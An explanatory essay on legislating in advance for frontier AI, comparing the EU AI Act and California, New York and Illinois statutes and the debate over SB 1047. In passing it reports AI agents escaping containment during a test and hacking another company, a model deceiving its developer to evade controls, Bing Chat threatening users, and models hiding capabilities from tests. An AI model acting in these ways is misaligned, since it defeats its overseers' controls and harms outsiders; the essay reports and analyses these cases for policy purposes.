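# Making law and institutions now for AI systems that do not yet exist

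## What it means to legislate for AI that has not been built

Anticipatory legislation for artificial intelligence (AI) governs AI systems more capable than any in use when it is passed. Legislators more often pass safety laws after an accident or a series of injuries has shown them what to regulate. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and between September 2025 and July 2026 California, New York and Illinois each enacted a statute aimed at catastrophes that no AI system had yet caused. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Whether these governments were right to act early depends on how accurately legislators can describe a future system and how easily the law can be changed if the description turns out to be wrong.

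### Basic terms

Companies make the leading AI systems by training them. A program works through an enormous body of text, images and other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called the model's weights, until its output becomes useful. A model trained this way is called a foundation model if it is general enough to serve many purposes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models of their time. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report in the same month that he vetoed an AI bill.

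A court would struggle to apply a phrase like "most capable", so legislators instead use a threshold, a measurable level at which a legal duty begins. They usually measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The three American states all set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, which would take a machine doing a billion billion operations every second about three years. The same states also use a revenue threshold, reserving their heaviest duties for developers that bring in more than $500 million a year. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

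A framework law is a statute that sets up duties, offices, reporting channels and powers to revise, and leaves many detailed rules for later. In the American statutes, "frontier AI framework" refers instead to a company's own written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk.

In ordinary speech an AI incident is anything that goes wrong with an AI system. The legal terms are much narrower. Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of a short list of harms:

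- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The American states define a "critical safety incident" in four categories, worded identically in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the Californian statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Two require a death or bodily injury, either because somebody stole or tampered with a model's weights or because the developer lost control of the model. A third covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term reserved for risks of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The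 fourth requires no harm and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A near miss is an event that caused no reportable harm but could foreseeably have done so. Suppose an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one, obtains the passwords to a hospital's network, but an engineer happens to notice and shuts it down before anyone is harmed. None of the three state statutes requires the company to report this unless the agent also deceived its developer in the way just described. The event is still a control incident, whether or not an outsider is harmed, because the agent took significant action that nobody had instructed and breached its operator's controls.

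### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, described the underlying difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what to change, because its effects appear only once many people use it. By then, firms have invested and customers depend on the product, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Later writers call the first half of this dilemma the information problem and the second half the power problem.

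AI poses both an information problem and a power problem. Bommasani and colleagues report that experts disagree about how probable severe harms are and that no rigorous science of AI evaluation exists. They also point to the internet, where early design and governance choices constrained what anyone could do later. Some AI developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A legislature can stop a company from offering a service, but it has no practical way to recall copies of a model from private computers around the world.

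The dilemma differs from the pacing problem, Larry Downes's observation in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while law changes incrementally. A quicker legislature would ease the pacing problem but not the information problem, because working faster would not tell legislators any more about a machine that has not been built. People often treat the dilemma and the pacing problem as the same, and Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a critic of precautionary regulation, considers the dilemma little more than a restatement of the pacing problem.

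Some people answer the dilemma with the precautionary principle, which has a mild and a severe version. Under the mild version, set out in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The severe version, which Thierer attacks, would hold back an innovation until its developers prove it harmless. Collingridge instead proposed intelligent trial and error, with decisions spread among many people, technology that stays flexible, and mistakes that come early and do little damage. He also advised against technologies whose design rules out this process. Both parts of his advice have supporters in the AI debate, since one person may think a flexible statute is enough and another may think advanced AI allows no second try.

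### Commanding conduct and building capacity

A legislature can use a statute to command conduct, for example by banning the building or sale of a system. It can also use one to give the state new capacity, by creating an office, opening a channel for reports or granting a power to revise the rules. These two uses differ greatly in the foresight they require.

A conduct rule must describe what it forbids. In July 2026 the EU added a ban to the AI Act on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the ban to the spread of such systems, including "nudification" apps, since the original Act. By then the harm was familiar enough for the drafters to draw fine distinctions. A company may not market a system meant to generate such material, or one that lacks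 reasonable safeguards when such output is foreseeable and reproducible. It may still develop the technical ability to generate images, and the intimate-image ban does not cover cartoons. Drafters who had never seen these apps in use would have struggled to draw these distinctions.

Lawmakers can write capacity rules, which build the government's ability to oversee AI, with much less knowledge of future systems. California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. From 1 January 2027, the office must also give the legislature an anonymized summary of those reports each year. By the same date, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but only the legislature can change them. New York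 gave its new office rulemaking authority, so the office can set or change detailed rules and add reporting requirements without a new act of the legislature. Large developers pay the office's running costs.

Capacity can also include people outside government. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and the other requires a state register of AI auditors by 2029. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was establishing its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Laws that build capacity, like those that regulate conduct, can therefore be criticised as premature.

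Real statutes mix the two kinds. A duty to report is a command, but its purpose is to give a regulator information. New York and Illinois back this duty with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must provide ownership details and contact names and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Although this resembles a licence, neither state makes permission depend on what the model can do.

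Capacity rules also have weaknesses. A reporting channel covers only events that meet its legal definition, so the definition brings back some of the information problem. In August 2026, for example, Californian officials decided that a break-in by OpenAI's agents fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Institutions may also not be ready on time. In its July 2026 amendments, the EU acknowledged that delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It therefore moved the deadlines for many "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses listed in the AI Act, to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out.

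### Why "future systems" is a moving class

In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed eight noteworthy frontier models, including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By December 2026, newer models had overtaken all eight. A statute that listed models by name would have been out of date within months, while one that refers to "the frontier" covers different models each year without anyone amending it.

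What counts as speculation also changes over time. In 2024 the Californian state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, undergo yearly outside audits and keep a way to shut the models down. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it that September. Within two years, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped containment during an internal test, reached the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

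Wiener told Mission Local that the critics had been wrong. The episode supports him on one point, because AI systems that get past their developer's containment and attack an outsider now exist. But the disasters that SB 1047 was meant to prevent have not happened, and a member of Congress who called mass death from AI hypothetical in 2024 could still call it that today. Some of the "future systems" of 2024 now exist and others do not, so anyone arguing about legislating for future systems needs to specify which ones they mean.

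SB 53, the narrower bill that Wiener then wrote and Newsom signed, was also written partly for future systems. According to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the statute's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. The law covers developers who have begun a training run and intend to use enough computing power, so its duties can apply before the model exists. The legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that this may require further legislation. A threshold that rises with the most advanced systems would miss those models.

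### The main statutes

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Passed | In force | Who receives incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024; amended 8 July 2026 | 1 August 2024, with duties phased in; amendments from 27 July 2026 | National market surveillance authorities for high-risk systems; the AI Office for general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services |
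| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; final text signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; company safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |

The EU has two reporting routes because its Act regulates both finished products and the general models underneath them. Under draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), makers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, while makers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models. The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) gives makers of high-risk systems at most 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of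 it. California also allows 15 days, counted from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. In all three states, a developer who discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

Only the European and Californian laws are in force, so the incidents of 2026 could test only those two. None of the laws has been settled for long. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and three months later she signed a replacement that follows California's law much more closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In California, Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026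 to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Two months later the governor's office released its next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

### Four positions

Some people want to build the framework now, with offices, reporting channels and powers of revision in place before the systems arrive, because a new institution needs years to become competent. Others would wait for evidence and limit law for now to evidence-seeking policy, such as disclosure rules and audits meant mainly to produce information about risks. Supporters of conditional law would have the legislature pass strict duties today that take effect only if a stated event occurs or a system crosses a stated threshold. A fourth group would ban the most advanced systems in advance, because there may be no chance to correct the law after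 the first serious failure.

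## The case for building the framework now

Supporters of an early framework do not have to know what advanced AI will do. In an international report on AI safety, 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described an "evidence dilemma" facing governments. Rules based on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave them unprepared or make the damage impossible to limit. Bommasani and colleagues took up this dilemma in their advice to California. Supporters of acting now try to escape it by choosing laws that remain useful even if their guesses about AI turn out wrong.

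### Institutions take years to build

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, rest the case for early action on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody can say with confidence what it will be able to do, what risks it will bring or how best to manage them.
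3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity to oversee it.

If all four hold, a government cannot wait for the systems to appear. Winter and Bullock recommend that it avoid heavy regulation for now and use the time to prepare to regulate well.

The fourth assumption is about governments, not AI, so anyone can check it against experience. A close comparison is the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which became law on 15 March 2022. It requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has written the detailed rule. Congress wanted that rule by autumn 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA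 Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reports that the target slipped a year, partly because a funding lapse delayed meetings with industry. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November 2026, so the reporting duty had not begun more than four and a half years after the Act became law.

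Hacking was a familiar threat when Congress passed the cyber incident reporting law in 2022, and CISA already existed, so a new AI regulator would have more groundwork to do. But the cyber rule covers large parts of American industry, while the frontier AI laws cover a handful of developers. California's SB 53 took effect three months after Governor Newsom signed it. A legislature can evidently create a reporting duty quickly when few companies are involved, but finding people who can interpret the reports takes longer.

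In Seoul in 2024, the German government committed to supporting the development of AI safety institutes, but its National Security Council did not decide to found a German one until 8 June 2026, according to LawAI, which also published Winter and Bullock's essay. The new institute then had to hire staff. Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important part of building capacity, and they say the US and EU governments struggle with it, partly because private employers can pay many times a government salary. One of their suggestions is a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency.

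They make a similar argument about information. An agency that starts collecting data on frontier models today will have learned how to protect and interpret it before a crisis, so it will make better decisions and take better care of companies' secrets than one that starts during the crisis. The burden can be small. By their estimate, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

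Lead time matters more if AI speeds up events. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, almost half a century of change at the old pace would happen during a rulemaking as long as CISA's. The paper therefore recommends starting early on institutions for subjects as remote as the rights of digital beings and property claims in space. It also considers which preparations can safely wait. The lead-time argument cannot settle that by itself, since some institutions are quick to build and others may never be needed.

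Companies also need time to prepare, and expecting a law may prompt them to start. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies and recommends that regulators use this signalling effect. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of how companies work than of what causes them to change.

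### The price of a late start

An example with invented numbers shows how much the building time matters. Suppose a regulatory regime costs 10 a year and would reduce the loss from a disaster by 200, from 1,000 to 800. If *p* is the chance of the disaster in any year, the regime saves 200 × *p* a year on average, which is more than it costs when *p* is above 5%.

Now suppose the regime takes two years to build, at the same 10 a year, and gives no protection until it is finished. The chance of disaster is close to zero today but will jump to 20% a year when a new kind of AI system arrives. A government that starts building on the day of the jump goes two years without protection and loses an average saving of 40 a year, or 80 in total. A government that starts today avoids this loss if the jump is at least two years away, but it pays 10 for each year before the jump. Starting today is cheaper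 if the jump comes within eight years.

The jump may also never come. Suppose it happens in four years or not at all, and the government can close the regime if it doesn't happen. Starting today then costs 40 for certain and saves 80 only if the jump happens, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of the jump is above one half. A small standby office that cost 2 a year and removed the two-year delay would cost 8 over the four years, and would be worth having at any chance above one in ten.

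This is why supporters of early action emphasize cheap preparation. Winter and Bullock go further, arguing that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount, since stakes this high would justify even a policy with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. The calculation supports this if the loss is large enough, but it also depends on the fraction of the loss that the regime would prevent. The example assumes this is a fifth. Nobody has measured it for any AI law, so the calculation is a poor guide to how much governments should spend.

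### Early choices harden

Bommasani and colleagues draw a second argument from the history of the internet. Its engineers, working on a US Defense Department project, wrote its protocols for a small community of users who trusted one another. Researchers soon saw the security risks. A 1976 article in *ACM Computing Surveys* documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to make systems more secure. Policymakers responded to individual incidents but did not change the underlying structure.

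In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program to count the machines connected to the internet. The program copied itself, Morris could not stop it, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10% of those machines. Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, but the weaknesses his worm had exploited remained. By the early 2000s internet providers, governments, copyright holders and many other groups had a stake in the network, and the opportunity to secure its foundations had passed.

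Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should ensure that developers build safety into AI early, and that oversight should cover risks nobody has observed yet. For example, AI systems that now work in isolation may later interact across networks, as computers did. Bommasani and colleagues also argue that evidence need not come from past harm. People can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode, and oil companies' own models forecast global warming fairly well decades ago.

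The internet's history is good evidence that technical choices become hard to change. It is weaker evidence that an early law would have helped, because Bommasani and colleagues do not identify a statute Congress could have passed in, say, 1980 that would have made the protocols secure. Their estimates of the damage are also inconsistent. They put the cost of the missed opportunity at "millions of dollars annually" but consumer losses at 0.9 to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars for the United States.

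Winter and Bullock, who also want governments to prepare early, read the same history differently. They think the American government's hands-off treatment of the young internet has aged well, and better than a 1992 law on home taping that the personal computer soon made obsolete. They add that regulatory regimes are also path-dependent and difficult to change. If so, a mistaken rule, like a mistaken protocol, can become hard to undo. In the invented example, a government that could not close its regime after four quiet years would go on paying 10 a year for nothing. Path dependence is therefore a reason to act before a technology settles, but also to put as little as possible in the statute that depends on a forecast.

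### Missing evidence as a reason to act

Members of Congress who opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a shortage of evidence is a reason to pass certain laws sooner, because waiting will not by itself produce that evidence and because the evidence that does emerge is biased.

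Companies choose what to disclose. Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web that Microsoft announced in February 2023, occasionally became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft corrected the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers could not learn from it. Some harms are also easier to study than others. Developers can easily train a model to stop making openly hostile remarks about a group of people, but subtler prejudice in its word choice persists and is harder to detect. Unprecedented harms leave no record until they occur. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings.

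The law can discourage companies from looking for dangers in their products. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice against putting product risks in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. A developer that investigates its own model thoroughly could therefore be producing evidence against itself. A general duty to document risks would weaken this incentive, because companies would no longer be allowed to leave risks unrecorded.

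Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. They concede that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing knowledge and usually cost much less.

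They list 15 goals for laws of this kind. A government would set up an institute to study AI risks and would require developers to register their frontier models, including those that they use only internally. Seven goals concern what developers must write down:

- the model's intended uses and basic facts such as its size
- their own assessment of its risks
- their plans for reducing those risks
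- what they observe after release
- their security measures
- the computing power they use
- any procedure for shutting the model down

An eighth goal is to have independent outsiders assess the risks and report their methods and findings. The authorities would receive all these documents in full, and the public would receive edited versions. Courts could compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors, which would pressure each company to match the most careful one. The remaining goals are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and ensure that substantial incidents are reported.

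Casper and colleagues judged seven jurisdictions against the list in February 2025. Their verdicts add up as follows.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 (one only proposed) | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 (all only proposed) | 3 (all only proposed) | 9 |
| United States | 1 | 2 (both only proposed) | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |
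| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had met only one goal, the creation of an institute. None of the seven let courts compare developers' records, and only the EU had enacted incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted it too. The scores reflect which laws had been enacted, not how much anyone had learned from them. Many of the EU's duties had not yet taken effect.

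Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that registration of AI models should come early. Governments regulate companies, medical devices and pesticides by first requiring them to be registered. The United States has no such register for AI models, and the disclosure statements in the New York and Illinois laws do not cover what a model can do. Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a national register in 2023. Developers would tell the government in confidence how large a model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and what they know of its dangers, but they would not have to meet any safety standard. The threshold would sit just above the largest model then available, OpenAI's GPT-4. They chose that size because it marked the limit of the government's knowledge, and did not claim that danger began there. This removes much of the guesswork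 from the law, since a legislature can more easily identify what its officials do not know than predict which models will be dangerous. Hadfield hopes that the register's staff would become the "seed crystal" of any later regulator.

An early law on incident reporting can still miss the evidence it was meant to collect. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise the three state laws for requiring a developer to judge whether an act of deception by its model shows a materially greater catastrophic risk before the duty to report applies. Often nobody can judge this without the facts that a report would supply. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected events and security failures even when nobody is hurt, and would give officials the staff to analyse the reports and the power to adjust the reporting categories.

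The obvious objections to the 15 goals are that they are a heavy burden and that they would lead to stricter regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers had already promised to do much of this voluntarily, and that any stricter rules would follow because the new information had persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. The first reply is convincing for the largest companies but not for a small developer that crosses a threshold. Casper and colleagues dismiss the burden on such a developer as some extra paperwork, without estimating how much.

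People disagree less about this kind of law than the debate suggests. A 2024 article with Rishi Bommasani as first author, one of those that Casper and colleagues criticise, called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Bommasani then became a lead writer of the California report, which recommends disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The two positions are consistent, because a duty to report commits a government to very little.

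### Political windows

Supporters also fear that the chance to legislate will pass. Bommasani and colleagues warn that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely" and cite tobacco, where weak federal regulation overrode the more assertive measures that states had tried to take. In June 2025 a budget bill in Congress contained a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for up to ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills in Congress became law in 2023. They argue that if the provision had passed, Congress would probably not have reversed it or filled the gap with a substantial federal law any time soon.

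So far the window has widened, at least in the states. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025 in *Mapping AI Policy*, nearly double the number the year before, and almost 150 of them became law. Most did not concern catastrophes, and the total includes bills on deepfakes and biased decision-making. But California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws since Bommasani and colleagues' warning.

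An accident could also reopen a closed window for legislation. The LessWrong post *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* guesses that breakthroughs, public attention and crises drive new AI regulation, while acknowledging that nobody knows the mechanism. If the guess is right, some law will probably follow the first serious disaster whatever legislators do now, and the worry is how good it will be. Winter and Bullock expect an unprepared government to overreact, or to regulate so badly that it harms the industry without protecting the public. This is a better argument than the closing window because it needs no prediction about politics, only the premise that competence takes time to build.

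### From building capacity to restricting developers

Some writers use the same reasoning to support limits on what developers may build or release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) observes that governments have historically adapted to new technology after a catastrophe, and argues that this may be too late for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. It then examines requiring government approval for new models and classifying AI research as secret. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, asks governments to step in before development begins by defining which systems are too risky to build and requiring safety guarantees in advance. Its reasons are that dangerous abilities may appear only after release, that a model may recognise a test and hide what it can do, and that someone may steal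 a model before it leaves the laboratory.

These are good reasons to doubt that testing a finished model is enough. But if tests cannot reveal the dangers of an existing model, a developer can hardly prove that a model it has not yet trained will be safe, so requiring that proof comes close to a ban. The case for a ban has to rest on how bad and how likely the disaster is, not on how long institutions take to build.

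A wrong forecast can make a conduct rule much harder to justify. In the invented example, suppose the rule costs 30 a year because it also blocks useful products, and prevents only a twentieth of the loss because the legislature misjudged which systems would be dangerous. The yearly chance of disaster would then have to be 60%, rather than 5%, for the rule to pay for itself. By contrast, a reporting office that starts by watching for the wrong danger can move its staff to another one without losing the money it spent on training them.

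Building government capacity can still lead to government control. Under Hadfield's plan, commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered before using it, so a government could halt the model's use by suspending its registration. Hadfield regards this "off-switch" as an advantage, but a developer might reasonably see registration as an early form of licensing. Winter and Bullock accept that officials with new powers may look for occasions to use them, and they rely on elected politicians to keep watch. They leave wider emergency powers out of their programme because a government could use them to concentrate power in its own hands. They illustrate the danger with the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to be abusing such powers to punish the company for lawful positions it took in a contract negotiation. Leaving these powers out is a drawback,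 because the disasters that most worry people in this debate are the ones in which a government would have to act within days.

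## The case for waiting for evidence

People who would wait for evidence mostly accept laws that help a government learn more about AI. They object to laws that restrict which AI systems a company may train or release when no one has yet shown that those systems are dangerous. Such a law imposes burdens immediately, but its benefits depend on whether a forecast of danger is right. California nearly enacted one in 2024, and most of the arguments for waiting come from the dispute over that bill, SB 1047.

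### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and to expensively modified versions of them. Its aim was to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
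- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable gravity

Before training, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, write a safety protocol, and publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train such a model.

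Most of these duties would have produced information. The central prohibition, however, would have barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. For a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that imminently threatened public safety, the state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

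### The letters and the veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Bengio, Hinton and two other senior academics were more certain, calling the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024).

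The most detailed case against the bill came from Democrats in Congress. On 7 August 2024, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, objecting to "premature requirements based on underdeveloped science". She argued that developers had no standard test for determining with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm, yet the bill would hold them liable based on guidance that did not yet exist.

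Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that the federal standards agency had just issued detailed draft guidance and that the largest developers had already promised to run such tests. The bill referred to standards and industry practice as they developed, so it would not go out of date. He wrote that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never legislate. This answers the complaint that developers would have no guidance well. But guidance on testing does not define how much risk is "unreasonable", and a developer might have learned the answer only in court.

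On 15 August Lofgren and seven other Californian members of the House wrote to Newsom. They told him that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Casper and colleagues quote a passage in which the members accept that the risks may justify the precaution, but say that current evidence suggests otherwise. The members were therefore judging the evidence in 2024, and did not rule out that the dangers would become real.

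Wiener had already rejected the word "existential" when Lofgren used it in her first letter. He wrote that the bill was about new pathogens and attacks on the power grid, and that the legislature was dealing with deepfakes and discrimination in some of the roughly 30 other AI bills it was considering.

After late amendments to the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the state assembly. They now praised the bill's public reporting requirements and supported its whistleblower protections, but they still saw no evidence that could justify such a restrictive law. To stop people from using AI to make weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to build them.

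Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wrote that any Californian law on AI had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

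His point about size has some merit. The bill required a state agency to update the compute threshold every year, but it fixed the $100 million minimum cost in the statute, so the agency could not have extended the law to a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same figure of 10^26 operations. An inaccurate threshold does less damage in a law that mainly requires disclosure. His point about high-risk settings is weaker, because a model could help someone make a biological weapon through an ordinary chatbot.

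In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, Mission Local asked the signatories whether they had changed their minds. Lofgren and Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill. Most of the others declined to comment or did not reply. Khanna blamed the hack on reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding success, and argued for a federal AI safety institute that would regulate it. Regulating a training method would be at least as intrusive as SB 1047, so he now seems to object more to state law than to early law. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats".

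Wiener says SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have advanced state policy by about two years. That estimate may be too generous for audits, because the duty to hire an auditor would have begun only in January 2026, and the state could have had at most one round of audits by the time of the hack that summer. Still, audit reports and test records are the kind of evidence that the bill's opponents said was missing.

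### Marginal risk

The idea of marginal risk makes the demand for evidence more precise. Marginal risk is the extra risk that AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology, such as search engines. Suppose, hypothetically, that criminals break into 20 hospital networks a year using ordinary tools and would break into 25 with a new AI model. The marginal risk is 5 break-ins a year. Even a perfect law on AI models could prevent only those 5, whereas better network security could prevent any of the 25.

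Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in a 2024 post quoted by Casper and colleagues that governments should depart from current regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. He said that discussion of these risks still rested on "research questions and hypotheticals".

Five days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) made a more moderate argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wanted strong evidence before governments committed to a policy, because major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risk could do more harm than good. They proposed research on AI's marginal risk in each area, from scams to biological weapons. They also noted that no solid evidence supported the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI.

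They did not apply this high standard to gathering information. The same article suggests a register of capable models and calls for reports of misuse and for early-warning systems "as soon as possible". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was one of its 17 signatories. On the day of the veto, Newsom named her one of three experts who would help lead California's work on AI safeguards (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). The California report that followed, by Bommasani and colleagues, also favours transparency and counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence.

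Casper and colleagues think the 2024 article's proposals for further research are too vague to act on. They also found that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. Casper and colleagues draw a parallel with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. This is a good reason to ask who pays for the evidence, but the authors' ties don't make the article's argument any better or worse.

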